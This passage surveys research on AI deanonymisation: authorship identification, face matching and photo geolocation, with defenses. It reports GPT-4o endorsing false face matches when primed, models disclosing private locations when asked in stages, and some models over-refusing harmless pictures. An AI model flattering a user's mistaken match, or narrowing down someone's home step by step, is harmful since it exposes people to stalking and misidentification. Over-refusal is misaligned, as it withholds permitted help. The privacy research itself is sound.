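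Other writers got similar results. FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) recounts that Megan McArdle, a Washington Post columnist, found Claude needed 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel to identify her, and even fewer of the eulogy she gave for her mother. In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026) describes himself as one of the most minor people to have written anything online, but reports that Claude reliably identified his writing even though it denied knowing him.

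Participants in a LessWrong discussion, also titled *Claude knows who you are*, had more mixed results. One gave an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fiction from a site that requires registration. The model recognized the genre but named the wrong author. Another participant began to doubt that Claude was recognizing style, even though Opus 4.7 ranked the right name first for several articles.

Settings can also contaminate these tests. A reader who tried to repeat Piper's experiment kept getting Alexander and Yglesias as answers, then noticed that his saved preferences listed writers he liked, including those two. After he deleted the list, Claude named Piper every time. Desai and colleagues saw a more direct leak in an early trial, when Claude's coding tool quoted the account holder's email address while identifying the author of something that person had written. They ran nearly all their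 tests through an API instead.

Another reader suspected that Claude guessed Piper because she was known for asking this question. Nobody has tested that, and it wouldn't explain why Claude recognized McArdle or Stevens.

### Well-known writers and everyone else

In *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, Justis Mills argues that identifying authors by their writing style works on well-known writers and that most people needn't worry yet. Piper is famous within a particular niche and writes in its typical style, so a model that detects the niche may well guess her. Mills had blogged under his own name for over ten years, but Claude couldn't identify him even from a recent published post that accidentally included his blog's title.

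Piper's experiments support part of this. Claude failed to name friends of hers who had published little under their real names. When given one friend's messages from a private chat channel, it guessed two other members of that channel, one of whom was Piper. It attributed a second friend's writing to another friend. Piper suspects that friends pick up one another's writing habits. Such mistakes could do more damage than random ones, because a wrong guess is easier to believe when it names one of the writer's friends.

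Tests of later models show that Mills was right about exposure but overestimated how much a model needs. In Desai and colleagues' tests, Fable 5.2 identified 4% of new stories by authors with no profile on Goodreads, a book review site, and half of those by authors with 1,000 to 10,000 ratings there. But it also named the reviewers of 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews written for a 2020 machine learning conference. The reviews had never been public, and the 3,342 reviewers can't all have been famous. Evidently it was enough that they were researchers in a field whose papers are mostly online. When the model reported no familiarity with a reviewer's name, it identified none of that person's reviews.

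Fable 5.2's confidence was also a good guide to whether it was right. On the reviews, stories, papers and comments that were already public, its answers were correct 87% of the time when it gave a confidence of at least 25%. About one in eight of those answers still gave the wrong name, and the person asking may never see a confidence score.

### Recognizing an author and linking two strangers

None of these naming tests shows that a model can tell whether two writing samples come from the same unknown person. That depends on comparing the samples rather than remembering the author, as naming does, so it should work just as well for someone the model has never read.

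*Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) tested whether models could attribute texts without writing samples or remembered knowledge of the authors. The models had to assign each text to one of several authors identified only by anonymous labels. The best model, Gemma, got 43.3% right with three authors and 8.0% with 15. Random guessing would get 33.3% and 6.7%, so even the best model showed very little skill.

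The evidence for recognition is now strong, at least for people who have written a lot online, but the evidence for linking strangers by style alone is weaker. *AuthBench* measures such linking directly and finds that even the best models fail on short texts most of the time. The 2012 blog study is old, and the Hacker News and LessWrong results lack a reliable count of errors. In practice, an investigator would also use what the accounts' owners write about, which usually provides much more evidence.

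A model can also link posts by recognizing who wrote them. If it attributes two anonymous posts to the same handle, it has linked them to each other as well as to that account. A list of possible writers makes this easier. When given the conference's public list of reviewers, Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 76% of a sample of 2,000 reviews, up from 55% without the list, even though some reviewers had opted out of it.

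### Disguising a style

The obvious defense is to have software rewrite the text. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) distinguishes ordinary paraphrasing, which may preserve an author's style, from rewriting meant to hide it. Desai and colleagues tested the second kind by having Gemini 4 Argon disguise each text's style while keeping its meaning, then asking Opus 5.5 and Argon to name the author.

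| Texts | Model naming the author | Correct before rewriting | Correct after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews | Both | 40.7–41.2% | 14.9–15.6% |
| Published peer reviews | Both | 20.8–23.5% | 14.8–15.2% |
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Stories | Argon | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| Research papers | Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | 31.4% |

Rewriting helped most with the private reviews and barely at all with research papers, whose content reveals who wrote them. It also did little for well-known writers. Opus 5.5 identified the writer for 32 of 34 stories by people very familiar to it, and still did so for about 27 after rewriting. Some of the improvement may come from the rewritten texts looking AI-generated, since the models rarely named anyone for such texts.

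A rewriting service also receives the original text. *Occluded Oculus* (2026) avoids this by running a model on the user's machine. The model translates text into another language and back, paraphrases it, or rewrites it in the voice of a random invented character. It often added the character's life story at the top and made characters Brazilian more often than any other nationality, so users would need to check the result before posting.

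Disguising a style by hand is difficult. One Hacker News user had created an account to see whether he could fool stylistic analysis, mainly by changing his sentence structure. Earlier tools had missed it, but costco's found it. Posting very little from each account is more promising, because costco's site needed about 10,000 characters per account. This helps less against a model trained on the writer's work. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 14% of stories under 500 words, compared with 43% of those over 4,000, although there were only about 30 stories in each group. Deleting old posts doesn't remove them from models already trained on them.

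Imitating another person is a different problem from hiding, because someone who only wants to hide doesn't need to pass as anyone in particular. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite one author's text in the styles of many others, and the verification systems didn't accept the results as the other authors' work.

Newer models may be better at imitating a person's writing style. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a Reddit handle and a forum, had it write two comments in that user's style, and then asked it who had written them. For 45% of the 166 accounts it had recognized from real comments, it attributed at least one fake to the user it had imitated. The same model wrote and judged the fakes, so other systems might not misattribute them. Still, a user who asks an assistant whether a rival wrote an abusive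 post could be showing it a forgery.

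## Matching faces across images

Face recognition compares embeddings, as the newer stylometry systems do, but it is far more accurate. Apart from aging, a person's face rarely changes between photographs, while a writer can change their punctuation.

### From photograph to score

Suppose a program has to decide whether the same woman appears in the background of two holiday snapshots. It first detects the faces in each picture. Then it finds landmarks such as the eyes and nose, and aligns each face by rotating and resizing it until the landmarks sit in standard positions. The resulting pictures are very small. The seven open systems tested in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) all used squares of 112 × 112 pixels.

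A neural network turns each square into an embedding, usually a list of several hundred numbers. Developers train it much as researchers train the stylometry networks. The developers only need to label which photographs show the same person, so "person 4,017" works as well as a name.

The program then compares two embeddings, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

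The top line multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by the bottom line removes the effect of the numbers' overall size. Lists with the same proportions score 1, and unrelated lists score about 0. With only two numbers per face, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0.

Finally, the program counts any pair that scores above a threshold as a match. In *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification* (2026), pairs of photographs of the same person scored 0.71 on average, and pairs showing different people scored 0.04. The standard deviation was 0.08 for both. A threshold of 0.4 would be roughly four standard deviations from either average, so it would rarely give the wrong result on photographs like those.

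Face-matching scores for the same person drop when part of the face is missing. When Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini filled in the hidden part of masked faces in a test, the restored faces scored only 0.34 to 0.52 on average against the originals, because the models had partly invented them.

A face-matching program compares two pictures and produces a score and a yes-or-no answer on whether they show the same person. It doesn't need a name to do this, and it can supply one only if someone has already attached a name to a picture, as in a passport database.

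Dedicated systems are very accurate on good photographs. *Position* (2026), a paper about age-estimation software, reports that the best ones miss fewer than 1% of true matches at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues, 2025) cites NIST tests on visa photographs in which the leading system missed 0.07% of true matches at that rate. With less cooperative subjects at border kiosks, the best system missed 3.4% at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000.

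### Searching among strangers

Suppose a face-matching system wrongly matches photos of two different people once in every 10,000 comparisons, on average. If someone uses it to compare a photo of one person with photos of 1,000 other people, the chance of at least one false match is about 9.5% (1 − 0.9999^1,000). With 10,000 other people, the chance rises to about 63%.

The searcher can use a stricter threshold, but the system will then miss more true matches. Keeping the chance of a false match among 1,000 strangers to 1% requires a false match rate of about 1 in 100,000.

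Lookalikes raise the risk of a false match further. The calculation treats every stranger as equally likely to match, but a sister or someone of the same age, sex and ethnicity is much more likely to match than a random person. If the false match rate among similar people is ten times higher, at 1 in 1,000, then searching 1,000 of them gives a 63% chance of at least one false match. A tenfold difference is realistic, since NIST's 2019 work on demographic effects found that false positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100.

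A search also puts the most similar faces at the top of the list, so someone checking the results by eye may not catch its mistakes. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency* explains that photographs of one person can look completely different and photographs of two people can look alike. In results collected by *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), people with no training in comparing faces were right about 90% of the time on sharp, well-lit, front-facing pairs, and 66% of the time when pose, lighting and expression varied. Their median accuracy was 68% on pairs that had also confused an algorithm, though only 31 people took that test. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) found that how well people catch false matches also depends on which algorithm produced them and how strictly it was set.

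### Sorting a photo library

Photo apps use the same embeddings to sort a library by person. The app detects every face, computes its embedding and groups faces with similar embeddings. It then shows the user a row of faces, one for each group of pictures. The user can name a group or leave it unnamed, since the app links the pictures without needing a name.

If nearly all of the 79,800 comparisons among the club secretary's pictures involve different people, a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 produces about eight false links. A crude method merges two groups whenever a picture in one matches a picture in the other, so a single false link would combine two people's pictures into one file. More careful methods compare whole groups before merging them. They tend to split one person's pictures into several groups, perhaps with and without glasses, but the user can easily join these.

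Apple's researchers explained in 2021 that the company's Photos app compares upper bodies as well as faces, so it can recognize someone who has turned away from the camera. Clothing helps only with pictures taken around the same time, because people change clothes.

### Asking a general model

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. A user can upload two pictures and ask whether they show the same person, even though nobody designed the model for this or chose a threshold for what counts as a match.

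Models of this kind contain a part that turns images into embeddings. In *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks*, Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025) took these embeddings from 41 open models, some of which only process images, and used cosine similarity to compare the embeddings of different images. "Zero-shot" means the researchers didn't train the models for the task. They set the false match rate at 1% and measured the true match rate, which is the share of same-person pairs correctly matched.

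| Test set | Pairs | Best true match rate |
|---|---|---|
| LFW | Everyday photographs, mostly of public figures | 96.8% |
| CFP | Two front views | 95.6% |
| CFP | Front view and profile | 87.6% |
| CPLFW | Large differences in pose | 43.3% |
| AgeDB | 5-year age gap | 64.5% |
| AgeDB | 10-year age gap | 54.0% |
| AgeDB | 20-year age gap | 34.9% |
| AgeDB | 30-year age gap | 21.2% |

Random guessing would give 1%, so even the result in the last row is better than chance. But each row gives the result of the best model for that row, and no single model did this well on every row. A 1% false match rate is also lax, since a search among 1,000 strangers would produce about ten false matches.

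Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, instead asked open models to answer yes or no to whether each pair of images showed the same person. Half the pairs did, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%, and several models scored close to that. The best one got 93.3% right on LFW but only 66.0% on pairs with a 30-year age gap. A dedicated face recognition system got 99.8% and 98.3% on the same two tests.

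The gap between dedicated systems and general models grows when false matches have to be rare. Sony and colleagues compared the two using photographs of 50,000 people. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, AdaFace, a widely used dedicated system, accepted 99.3% of true matches, and the best general model accepted 50.2%.

How the images are cropped affects these comparisons. On LFW, one general model's true match rate rose from 65.0% to 81.7% when the pictures included hair, ears and shoulders as well as the face, while AdaFace's fell from 99.1% to 77.3%. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel used cropped faces, which probably lowered the general models' scores.

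Newer general models are catching up with dedicated face recognition systems. *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues, 2026) tested both on 200,000 LFW pairs, giving the general models the wider pictures and the dedicated systems aligned crops. The equal error rate, the point at which a system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects the same share of pairs, was 1.3% for Google's open model Gemma 4 31B and 5.6% for the best dedicated system.

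The dedicated systems may have been at a disadvantage, so this result may overstate Gemma's lead. They missed about 6% of true matches at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 and almost exactly the same share at 1 in 10,000. A stricter threshold normally raises the miss rate by more than that, so the steady 6% suggests that some of the crops were faulty, perhaps because they showed a bystander's face. When Sony and colleagues tested AdaFace on the same collection, it missed only 0.9% at the stricter threshold.

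At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, Gemma missed 21.4% of true matches. One likely reason is that it mostly gave scores in steps of 0.05, which leaves few places to set a threshold. It may also have recognized some of the public figures in LFW instead of comparing their faces, and recognition wouldn't help it match two pictures of a stranger.

### The leading commercial models

There are fewer tests of commercial models, and they cover older models. In *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, Elobaid (2026) found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 90.0% of face pairs correctly, compared with 69.5% to 75.8% for the open models in the same test. Elobaid didn't test a dedicated face-matching system, but 90% would be a poor result for such a system on ordinary photographs.

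Sony and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, xAI's Grok-4 and the face-recognition model AdaFace on 4,000 pairs from surveillance-style images, chosen because AdaFace found them hardest. GPT-4o got 74% right, Grok-4 59% and AdaFace 42%. Because of how the pairs were chosen, these scores don't show that the commercial models are better at matching faces. The set included 2,000 pairs of different people with high AdaFace scores, and AdaFace got every one of those wrong. GPT-4o declined to score 221 pairs, which counted as errors. On a broader set of 24,489 pairs, combining either commercial model's scores with AdaFace's brought no improvement.

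The wording of the question greatly affected GPT-4o's answers. In a smaller test, the researchers used 50 pairs of different people that AdaFace had wrongly matched. When they told GPT-4o that AdaFace considered each pair a match and asked it to explain why, it rejected only 6 of the 50. When they asked neutrally whether the two pictures showed the same person, it rejected all 50. Someone convinced that a stranger in a photograph is their former partner is likely to ask the first kind of question, and may get a detailed explanation that supports their mistake.

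A detailed explanation of a face match isn't evidence that the match is correct. *VerLM* (Hannan, Bukhari and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to explain its face comparisons using examples written by another language model, which had been given the correct answer for each pair. A model trained this way learns to write plausible reasons for an answer, which may differ from how it reached that answer.

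None of these tests covers the commercial models on sale in late 2026. Gemma's results suggest that those models would do well at comparing two clear, recent photographs. They have not been tested against a dedicated system at a very low false match rate or on photographs taken 30 years apart.

### Errors by ethnicity and sex

A single threshold can produce very different error rates for different groups. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) asked nine small open models to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely it was that two faces belonged to the same person. They excluded one model from the analysis because it gave only two different scores.

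The best general-purpose model had an equal error rate of 8.5% on IJB-C, a collection of photographs and video frames, and 34.4% on RFW, a collection built to compare ethnic groups. FaceLLM-8B, a model adapted for faces, did better, with rates of 5.1% and 29.5%. Öztürk and colleagues attribute the difference between the collections to the number of images per person. IJB-C had an average of about 20, which let the models combine many comparisons, while RFW had fewer than four. Matching people from a single snapshot of each is closer to the RFW test.

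All eight models did worst on African faces on RFW, but five of the eight did worst on Caucasian faces on IJB-C, the reverse of the usual finding for dedicated systems. Differences between women and men were smaller, from 0.1 to 3.8 percentage points.

These figures use each group's own best threshold, which hides part of the problem. With one threshold for everyone on RFW, FaceLLM's false match rate differed by 48 percentage points between the best and worst groups, a ratio of 4.8, which implies rates of about 13% and 60%. A person in the worst group would be far more likely to be mistaken for somebody else. A model can also look fair because it performs poorly for every group. The model with the most even false match rates on RFW was barely better than chance.

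In Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel's yes-or-no test, which also used RFW, the general model that did best on LFW got 76.7% right for Caucasian faces and 60.4% for African faces. The dedicated system scored between 97.7% and 99.3% for all four groups. In Elobaid's test, Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst on Asian women, at 80.1%, but that figure could be off by about seven points because each group had only 120 samples.

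### Links without the face

A tattoo, an unusual coat, a bedroom or a dog can link pictures of a person even when the face is hidden, much as mentions of beekeeping and night shifts can link accounts. Rarer items count for more, as rarer films did in the Netflix data, so a hand-painted jacket is better evidence than a common gray sofa.

A clue can link images to a person, a home or a social group. A tattoo stays on one person for years. A bedroom wall links pictures to a home and may help locate it, but two flatmates can both post from the same room. A dog or a regular companion points to a household or a circle of friends, so two accounts that show the same dog may belong to a couple rather than one person.

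Person re-identification is the task of matching people across security cameras, and it is hardest when they change their clothes. In *VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification*, Dominguez-Dager, Cazorla and Lepetit (2026) tested it on 22 people recorded over seven months by seven cameras in an office. Two dedicated systems each searched for the same person. When their top choices differed, a general model, Qwen3.6-27B, reordered a combined shortlist of up to 16 images. With this step, the right person ranked first in 64.4% of searches, compared with 51.4% for the better dedicated system alone.

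The account-matching experiments divided the work in the same way. When the recordings were made on different days and the change of clothes mattered most, the combined system ranked the right person first less than 60% of the time. The setting was also favorable, because the person was always in the collection. Many images showed faces clearly, so the results don't measure how well clothing, build and posture would work alone.

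Small parts of the body can also help link images of the same person. *Balancing Foundation Models and Trait-Specific Learning for Forehead-Crease Recognition* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on recognizing people by the lines in their foreheads. GPT-4o did best of the three in one comparison, with an equal error rate of about 25%. A purpose-built system reached 8% in a separate evaluation.

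### Face search engines and camera glasses

A public face search engine lets anyone with a photograph search much of the web for a face. PimEyes, the best-known one, collects pictures from public web pages and stores embeddings of the faces in them. The user uploads a photograph and gets back similar faces, with links to the pages where they appeared. Clearview AI built a similar collection, largely from social media, but sells access mainly to police and other government agencies.

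PimEyes, a face search engine, returns links to pages with matching photos, and a caption on one of those pages often names the person. Even without a name, the results can link a photo on a company website to one from a party ten years earlier, a connection the person may never have expected anyone to make. Lookalikes are also a serious problem, because the engine searches the faces of far more than 1,000 strangers.

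Camera glasses let the wearer photograph someone without taking out a phone. In October 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, demonstrated a program that sent video from Meta's Ray-Ban glasses to a computer, which ran the faces through a face search engine. A language model inferred a likely name from the resulting pages, and the program then looked for details such as a home address. The students didn't release the program. The glasses only recorded the video, so keeping face recognition off the glasses would not have prevented the identification.

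In February 2026, the New York Times reported that Meta was planning a face recognition feature for its smart glasses, called Name Tag inside the company. It would let wearers identify people and learn about them through Meta's AI assistant. Meta was considering limiting the feature to identifying people the wearer was connected to on its services, or people with public accounts on a service such as Instagram. Even a feature that gave no names and only told wearers when they had seen a face before could reveal that the woman on the train was also at the gym on Tuesday.

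## Working out where photographs were taken

Phones often store a photograph's coordinates in EXIF data, a hidden part of the file. Facebook and Instagram remove this data from uploaded pictures, as Liu, Deng and colleagues explain in *Mission*, a 2025 study of photo geolocation. But the scene itself may still contain enough clues to show where the picture was taken.

### Narrowing down a scene

Georgia Tech's *Researchers Use GeoGuessr Champion to Test Geolocation Accuracy in VLMs* describes how an expert worked out where a picture of a road was taken. His expertise is in GeoGuessr, an online game about finding Google Street View scenes on a map. A house with white walls and a red hipped roof suggested Spain or Portugal. The trees looked like eucalyptus, which pointed to northern Portugal or Galicia in Spain. The signposts were flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal,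 so he correctly chose Galicia.

AI models cite the same sorts of clues. In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) used software to sort the clues mentioned in 596 answers in which three models named the right metropolitan area. The most common kinds included building styles, plants, license plates, street signs, road layouts and the design of public trash bins. OpenAI's o3 named a church in Suzhou, China, but could name only the city after the researchers covered the church's steel cross in the photograph. Covering the main clue in a picture of Cleveland made no difference, because o3 could still use the waterfront and railroad tracks.

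A model can be better at locating a photograph than at explaining its answer. *GeoRC* compares models' reasoning with 800 explanations by expert players, including the reigning world champion. The large commercial models rivaled the experts at locating scenes but lagged at explaining their answers.

Models can also use tools, for example to search the web for a shop's name or compare a likely street with a map. Jay, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities*, found that tools reduced distance errors by up to 30.6%. In a test by Luo and colleagues on 50 Street View pictures, o3 placed 16% within 564 meters of their true location without tools and 34% with them. In *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground* (2026), an agent proposes places and then looks for evidence for or against them. With Gemini 3.0 Flash, this raised accuracy by roughly 2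 to 7 percentage points, depending on how close a guess had to be to count as correct.

### How close the guesses come

In 2025, Liu, Deng and colleagues considered the accuracy of general models low in absolute terms. Their own system, Ethan, which guided a model through the clues step by step, placed 28.7% of pictures within 1 km and 59.2% within 25 km. It also won 85.4% of its GeoGuessr games. However, the shares they reported at each distance imply an average error of at most about 340 km, which is inconsistent with their reported average of 499 km.

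Winning at GeoGuessr says little about whether a system can find someone's street. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*, give the formula that players and researchers have worked out for the score on the world map, where d is the error in kilometers:

Score = 5,000 × e^(−10d / 14,917)

A guess 10 km away still earns about 4,967 of the 5,000 points.

Distance errors are more informative. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tested models without tools on 6,000 photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The researchers had removed pictures that nobody could locate, such as extreme close-ups.

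| Model | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |

Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 have almost the same median error, but Kimi K3 gets within 1 km of the correct location much more often. Anyone can download Kimi K3 and run it without the developer's oversight, so restrictions on commercial assistants wouldn't stop a determined user.

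Whether models locate photographs more accurately than people depends on which people they are compared with. Anthropic compares its results on Flickr photographs with a median error of 151 km for GeoGuessr's top division, but those players were locating Street View scenes. In *GeoAgent* (2026), where models could move through street scenes, Gemini 3.0 Flash had a median error of 5 km, compared with 996 km for the human reference group. Mao and colleagues used rounds from world championship finals and took the better of the two finalists' guesses in each. The average score of these guesses was equivalent to an error of 70 km, compared with 207 km for the best model, Claude Opus 4.8. The players had only a minute per round, but they could place their guesses on a map, while the models had to state coordinates.

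A model with a small median error can still be badly wrong on some photographs. Gemini's average error in *GeoAgent* was over 900 km because some of its guesses were extremely far off. Someone relying on such a guess could look in the wrong country or conclude that two pictures of the same place are unrelated.

Text can also reveal a location, so a caption can show where a photograph was taken when the image doesn't. Anthropic gave six models a week of old Twitter posts by each of 1,697 people and asked where each person lived. For 135 of them (8%), at least one model's guess was within 1 km of home. Most of the 135 had mentioned a place such as a dormitory or a street, and models probably located 23 of them by luck.

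### Photographs of people and their homes

Street scenes and holiday pictures don't show how well models locate selfies or pictures of someone's home. Luo and colleagues built DoxBench to test this. They took 500 photographs with iPhones in six areas of California, posing in many of them themselves, and sorted most of the pictures into three levels of risk:

- Level 1 shows an identifiable person away from home.
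- Level 2 shows a home or the area right next to it, without a person as the main subject.
- Level 3 shows an identifiable person at home.

A separate group of 46 pictures contains location clues mainly in reflections, such as those in a car's bodywork. The idea for this group came from a stalking case in which a reflection was crucial.

The researchers tested 11 models in 13 set-ups, because they ran two Claude models with and without extended reasoning. They compared the results with those of 268 people from an online work platform, who could search the web but had little experience of geolocation.

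| | Gave an address | Median error | Within 564 meters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.1% | 37.2 km | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.5% | 4.6 km | 19.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.4% | 4.4 km | 17.4% |
| o3 | 80.8% | 5.5 km | 14.7% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 0.4 km | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4, without extended reasoning | 24.0% | 30.0 km | 5.3% |

These are results for a single guess. The distance of 564 meters comes from California's legal definition of precise location. The last column counts every picture, but the median error covers only pictures for which the model gave an address. GPT-4o's median error may therefore be small because it answered only when the picture was easy. The researchers also removed outliers before calculating the distances, which hides the worst misses.

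To combine willingness to answer with accuracy, Luo and colleagues devised a measure called GLARE:

GLARE = H(R) + V × log₂(A₀ / (π × d₅₀ × d̄))

- V is the share of pictures for which the model gives an address.
- A₀ is the Earth's land area, about 148 million km².
- d₅₀ and d̄ are the median and mean errors.
- H(R) measures how unpredictable it is whether the model will answer. It is 0 if the model always or never answers, and 1 if it answers half the time.

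The fraction is the Earth's land area divided by the area of a circle around the guess. Each time the circle's area halves, a model that always answers gains one bit. GPT-5 had a mean error of 11.3 km, which makes the circle about 154 km². The fraction is about 960,000, or 19.9 bits. Multiplying by 0.784 and adding 0.75 for H(R) gives 16.3 bits, which the researchers multiply by 100 and report as 1,634.

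H(R) is the most that a model's choice to answer or refuse could reveal about the location, so it can overstate what the choice does reveal. The measure adds a full bit for a model that refuses half the time, even if it refuses at random and its refusals reveal nothing.

Luo and colleagues conclude that most of the models outperformed the human group, but that depends on the measure. With a single guess, eight of the 13 set-ups placed more pictures within 564 meters than the people did, but only four had a higher GLARE score. Someone obsessed with one person would probably also try harder than a paid worker with a batch of pictures.

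The most private pictures were the hardest to locate. Accuracy within 564 meters fell by about 11 percentage points from Level 1 to Level 2 and about 3 points from Level 2 to Level 3. It averaged only 3.5% for reflections.

### From a place to a link

A model can compare photographs from two accounts without knowing which city they show, so someone trying to link the accounts may not need to locate either one. If both accounts show the same water tower between the same two chimneys, seen from the same height, the photographs were probably taken from the same window or one very near it.

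Locating photographs helps link accounts when the pictures show different scenes. One account might show a playground and another a bakery, and only a map would show that they are on the same corner. How strongly a shared location links the accounts depends on how precise the location is and how many people live there. A circle with a radius of 1 km covers about 3.1 km², which would contain roughly 16,000 residents in a city with 5,000 people per square kilometer, but only about 60 in countryside with 20. A circle with a radius of 37 km covers 4,300 km², far too large an area to link two accounts without other evidence.

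Knowing when someone visits a place, as well as where it is, narrows down who they could be much further. Plenty of people visit a particular climbing gym, but few are there on Tuesday evenings and at a café beside the hospital at seven on Thursday mornings. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye and colleagues measured this effect in 15 months of mobile phone records for 1.5 million people. The records had no names and gave only the hour and the antenna that handled each call or message. Four points in time and place, picked at random from a person's records, were enough to single out 95% of people.

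Photographs would usually work less well than the four points, which were always correct because they came from the same records that the researchers searched. A photograph's location may be a guess, and people often post pictures days after taking them. An investigator also needs a second set of movements to compare with the first. Another account can supply one only if its owner posts from some of the same places. The geolocation tests can't be used to estimate how often such links would be right, because they measure distance from the true location rather than whether two accounts have the same owner.

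Linking one person's pictures can reveal a routine, even if they all come from one account. Six pictures from the same climbing gym, all taken on Tuesday evenings, suggest where that person will be the next Tuesday, while a single picture shows only where they were once.

### Naming the city but not the street

An assistant could give a less precise location for a photograph when the setting is private. Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*, tested whether 14 models do this. Contextual integrity is the idea that information should be shared in ways that fit the setting it came from.

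The researchers collected 1,200 photographs, most showing something sensitive, such as a bystander, a child or a protest. Human annotators decided whether a model should withhold the location, name only the country or city, or give the exact place. The researchers then simply asked each model where the picture was taken. o3 matched the annotators most often, at 49.7%, compared with 33.3% for random guessing among the three levels.

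| Model | Too precise | Too vague | Gave a location it should have withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47.6% | 7.1% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.6% | 6.9% | 86.0% |
| o3 | 38.9% | 11.4% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.5% | 22.0% | 54.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.5% | 39.2% | 20.4% |

The first two columns cover all the pictures, and the last covers only those whose location the annotators wanted withheld. Claude Sonnet 4 protected these locations best, but it was often too vague about other pictures, including ones people had evidently taken to show off a place.

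Most models were more likely to reveal locations they should have withheld when asked in stages, first for the country and then for something narrower. When asked this way, o3 gave a location for 99.2% of the pictures whose locations it should have withheld. An assistant that judges each question separately could let a user narrow a location down to the street through a series of questions that each seem reasonable.

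The annotators followed the researchers' guidelines, which required them to withhold the location of any picture showing, for example, a child or a politically sensitive event. Their decisions therefore don't measure what the people in the pictures would want. Two annotators agreed closely on a sample of 200 pictures, but partly because they were following the same guidelines.

Some models seem able to judge the right level without acting on it. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose correctly 66.6% of the time when it had the guidelines and a list of options, but only 47.5% of the time in ordinary answers. *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal calculations of four small open models just before they answered. A simple formula applied to those calculations identified the right level 54–59% of the time,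 while the models' answers were right only 28–47% of the time.

Chen and colleagues then used this signal to adjust the model's calculations while it wrote its answer. For one model, Qwen3.5-4B, the share of answers at the right level rose from 47.3% to 58.5%, and the share of pictures it located when it should have withheld the location fell from 82.7% to 54.2%. Retraining the model instead improved both figures more, to 64.2% and 29.6%, but it more than doubled the share of answers that were too vague, from 9.1% to 22.6%.

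Telling a model to refuse is simpler, but the results vary widely. When Luo and colleagues added an instruction describing their three risk levels, o3 stopped giving addresses for Level 3 pictures, but it also gave addresses for only 32% of harmless pictures, down from 100%. GPT-4.1 still answered 98% of the harmless requests, but also 54% of those about Level 3 pictures.

### Altering the picture before posting it

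People can also try to protect a picture themselves. In a small test by Luo and colleagues, blurring the revealing details reduced the share of pictures that o3 placed within 564 meters from 47% to 7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share fell only from 50% to 25%, because it could use the remaining clues. Cropping may not help much. Claude Opus 4.8 kept 98% of its score when Mao and colleagues showed it only the top or bottom half of each Street View scene.

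Adding random visual noise to photographs did not reliably stop o3 from locating them. A moderate level made o3 misread "Edgewood" on a street sign as "Englewood" and look in the wrong place. With more noise, o3 sometimes did better again, apparently because it ignored the unreadable sign and used other clues. Even at the strongest setting, which badly degraded the picture, o3 could still recognize a distinctive rock formation.

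Adversarial perturbations are small changes to a picture's pixels, calculated to mislead a model. In *GeoShield*, Liu, Jia and colleagues first have a language model describe the picture without mentioning anything geographical. They subtract the description's embedding from the picture's embedding, which leaves a rough representation of the place. They then adjust the pixels to move the picture's embedding away from the place and toward the description. Each color value can change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

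On Street View pictures, this reduced the share that GPT-4o placed within 1 km from 7.3% to 1.1%. Gemini 2.5's share fell only from 8.7% to 4.7%, so someone who got a poor answer from one model could try another. The protection survived image compression and blurring, which matters because websites often compress uploads.

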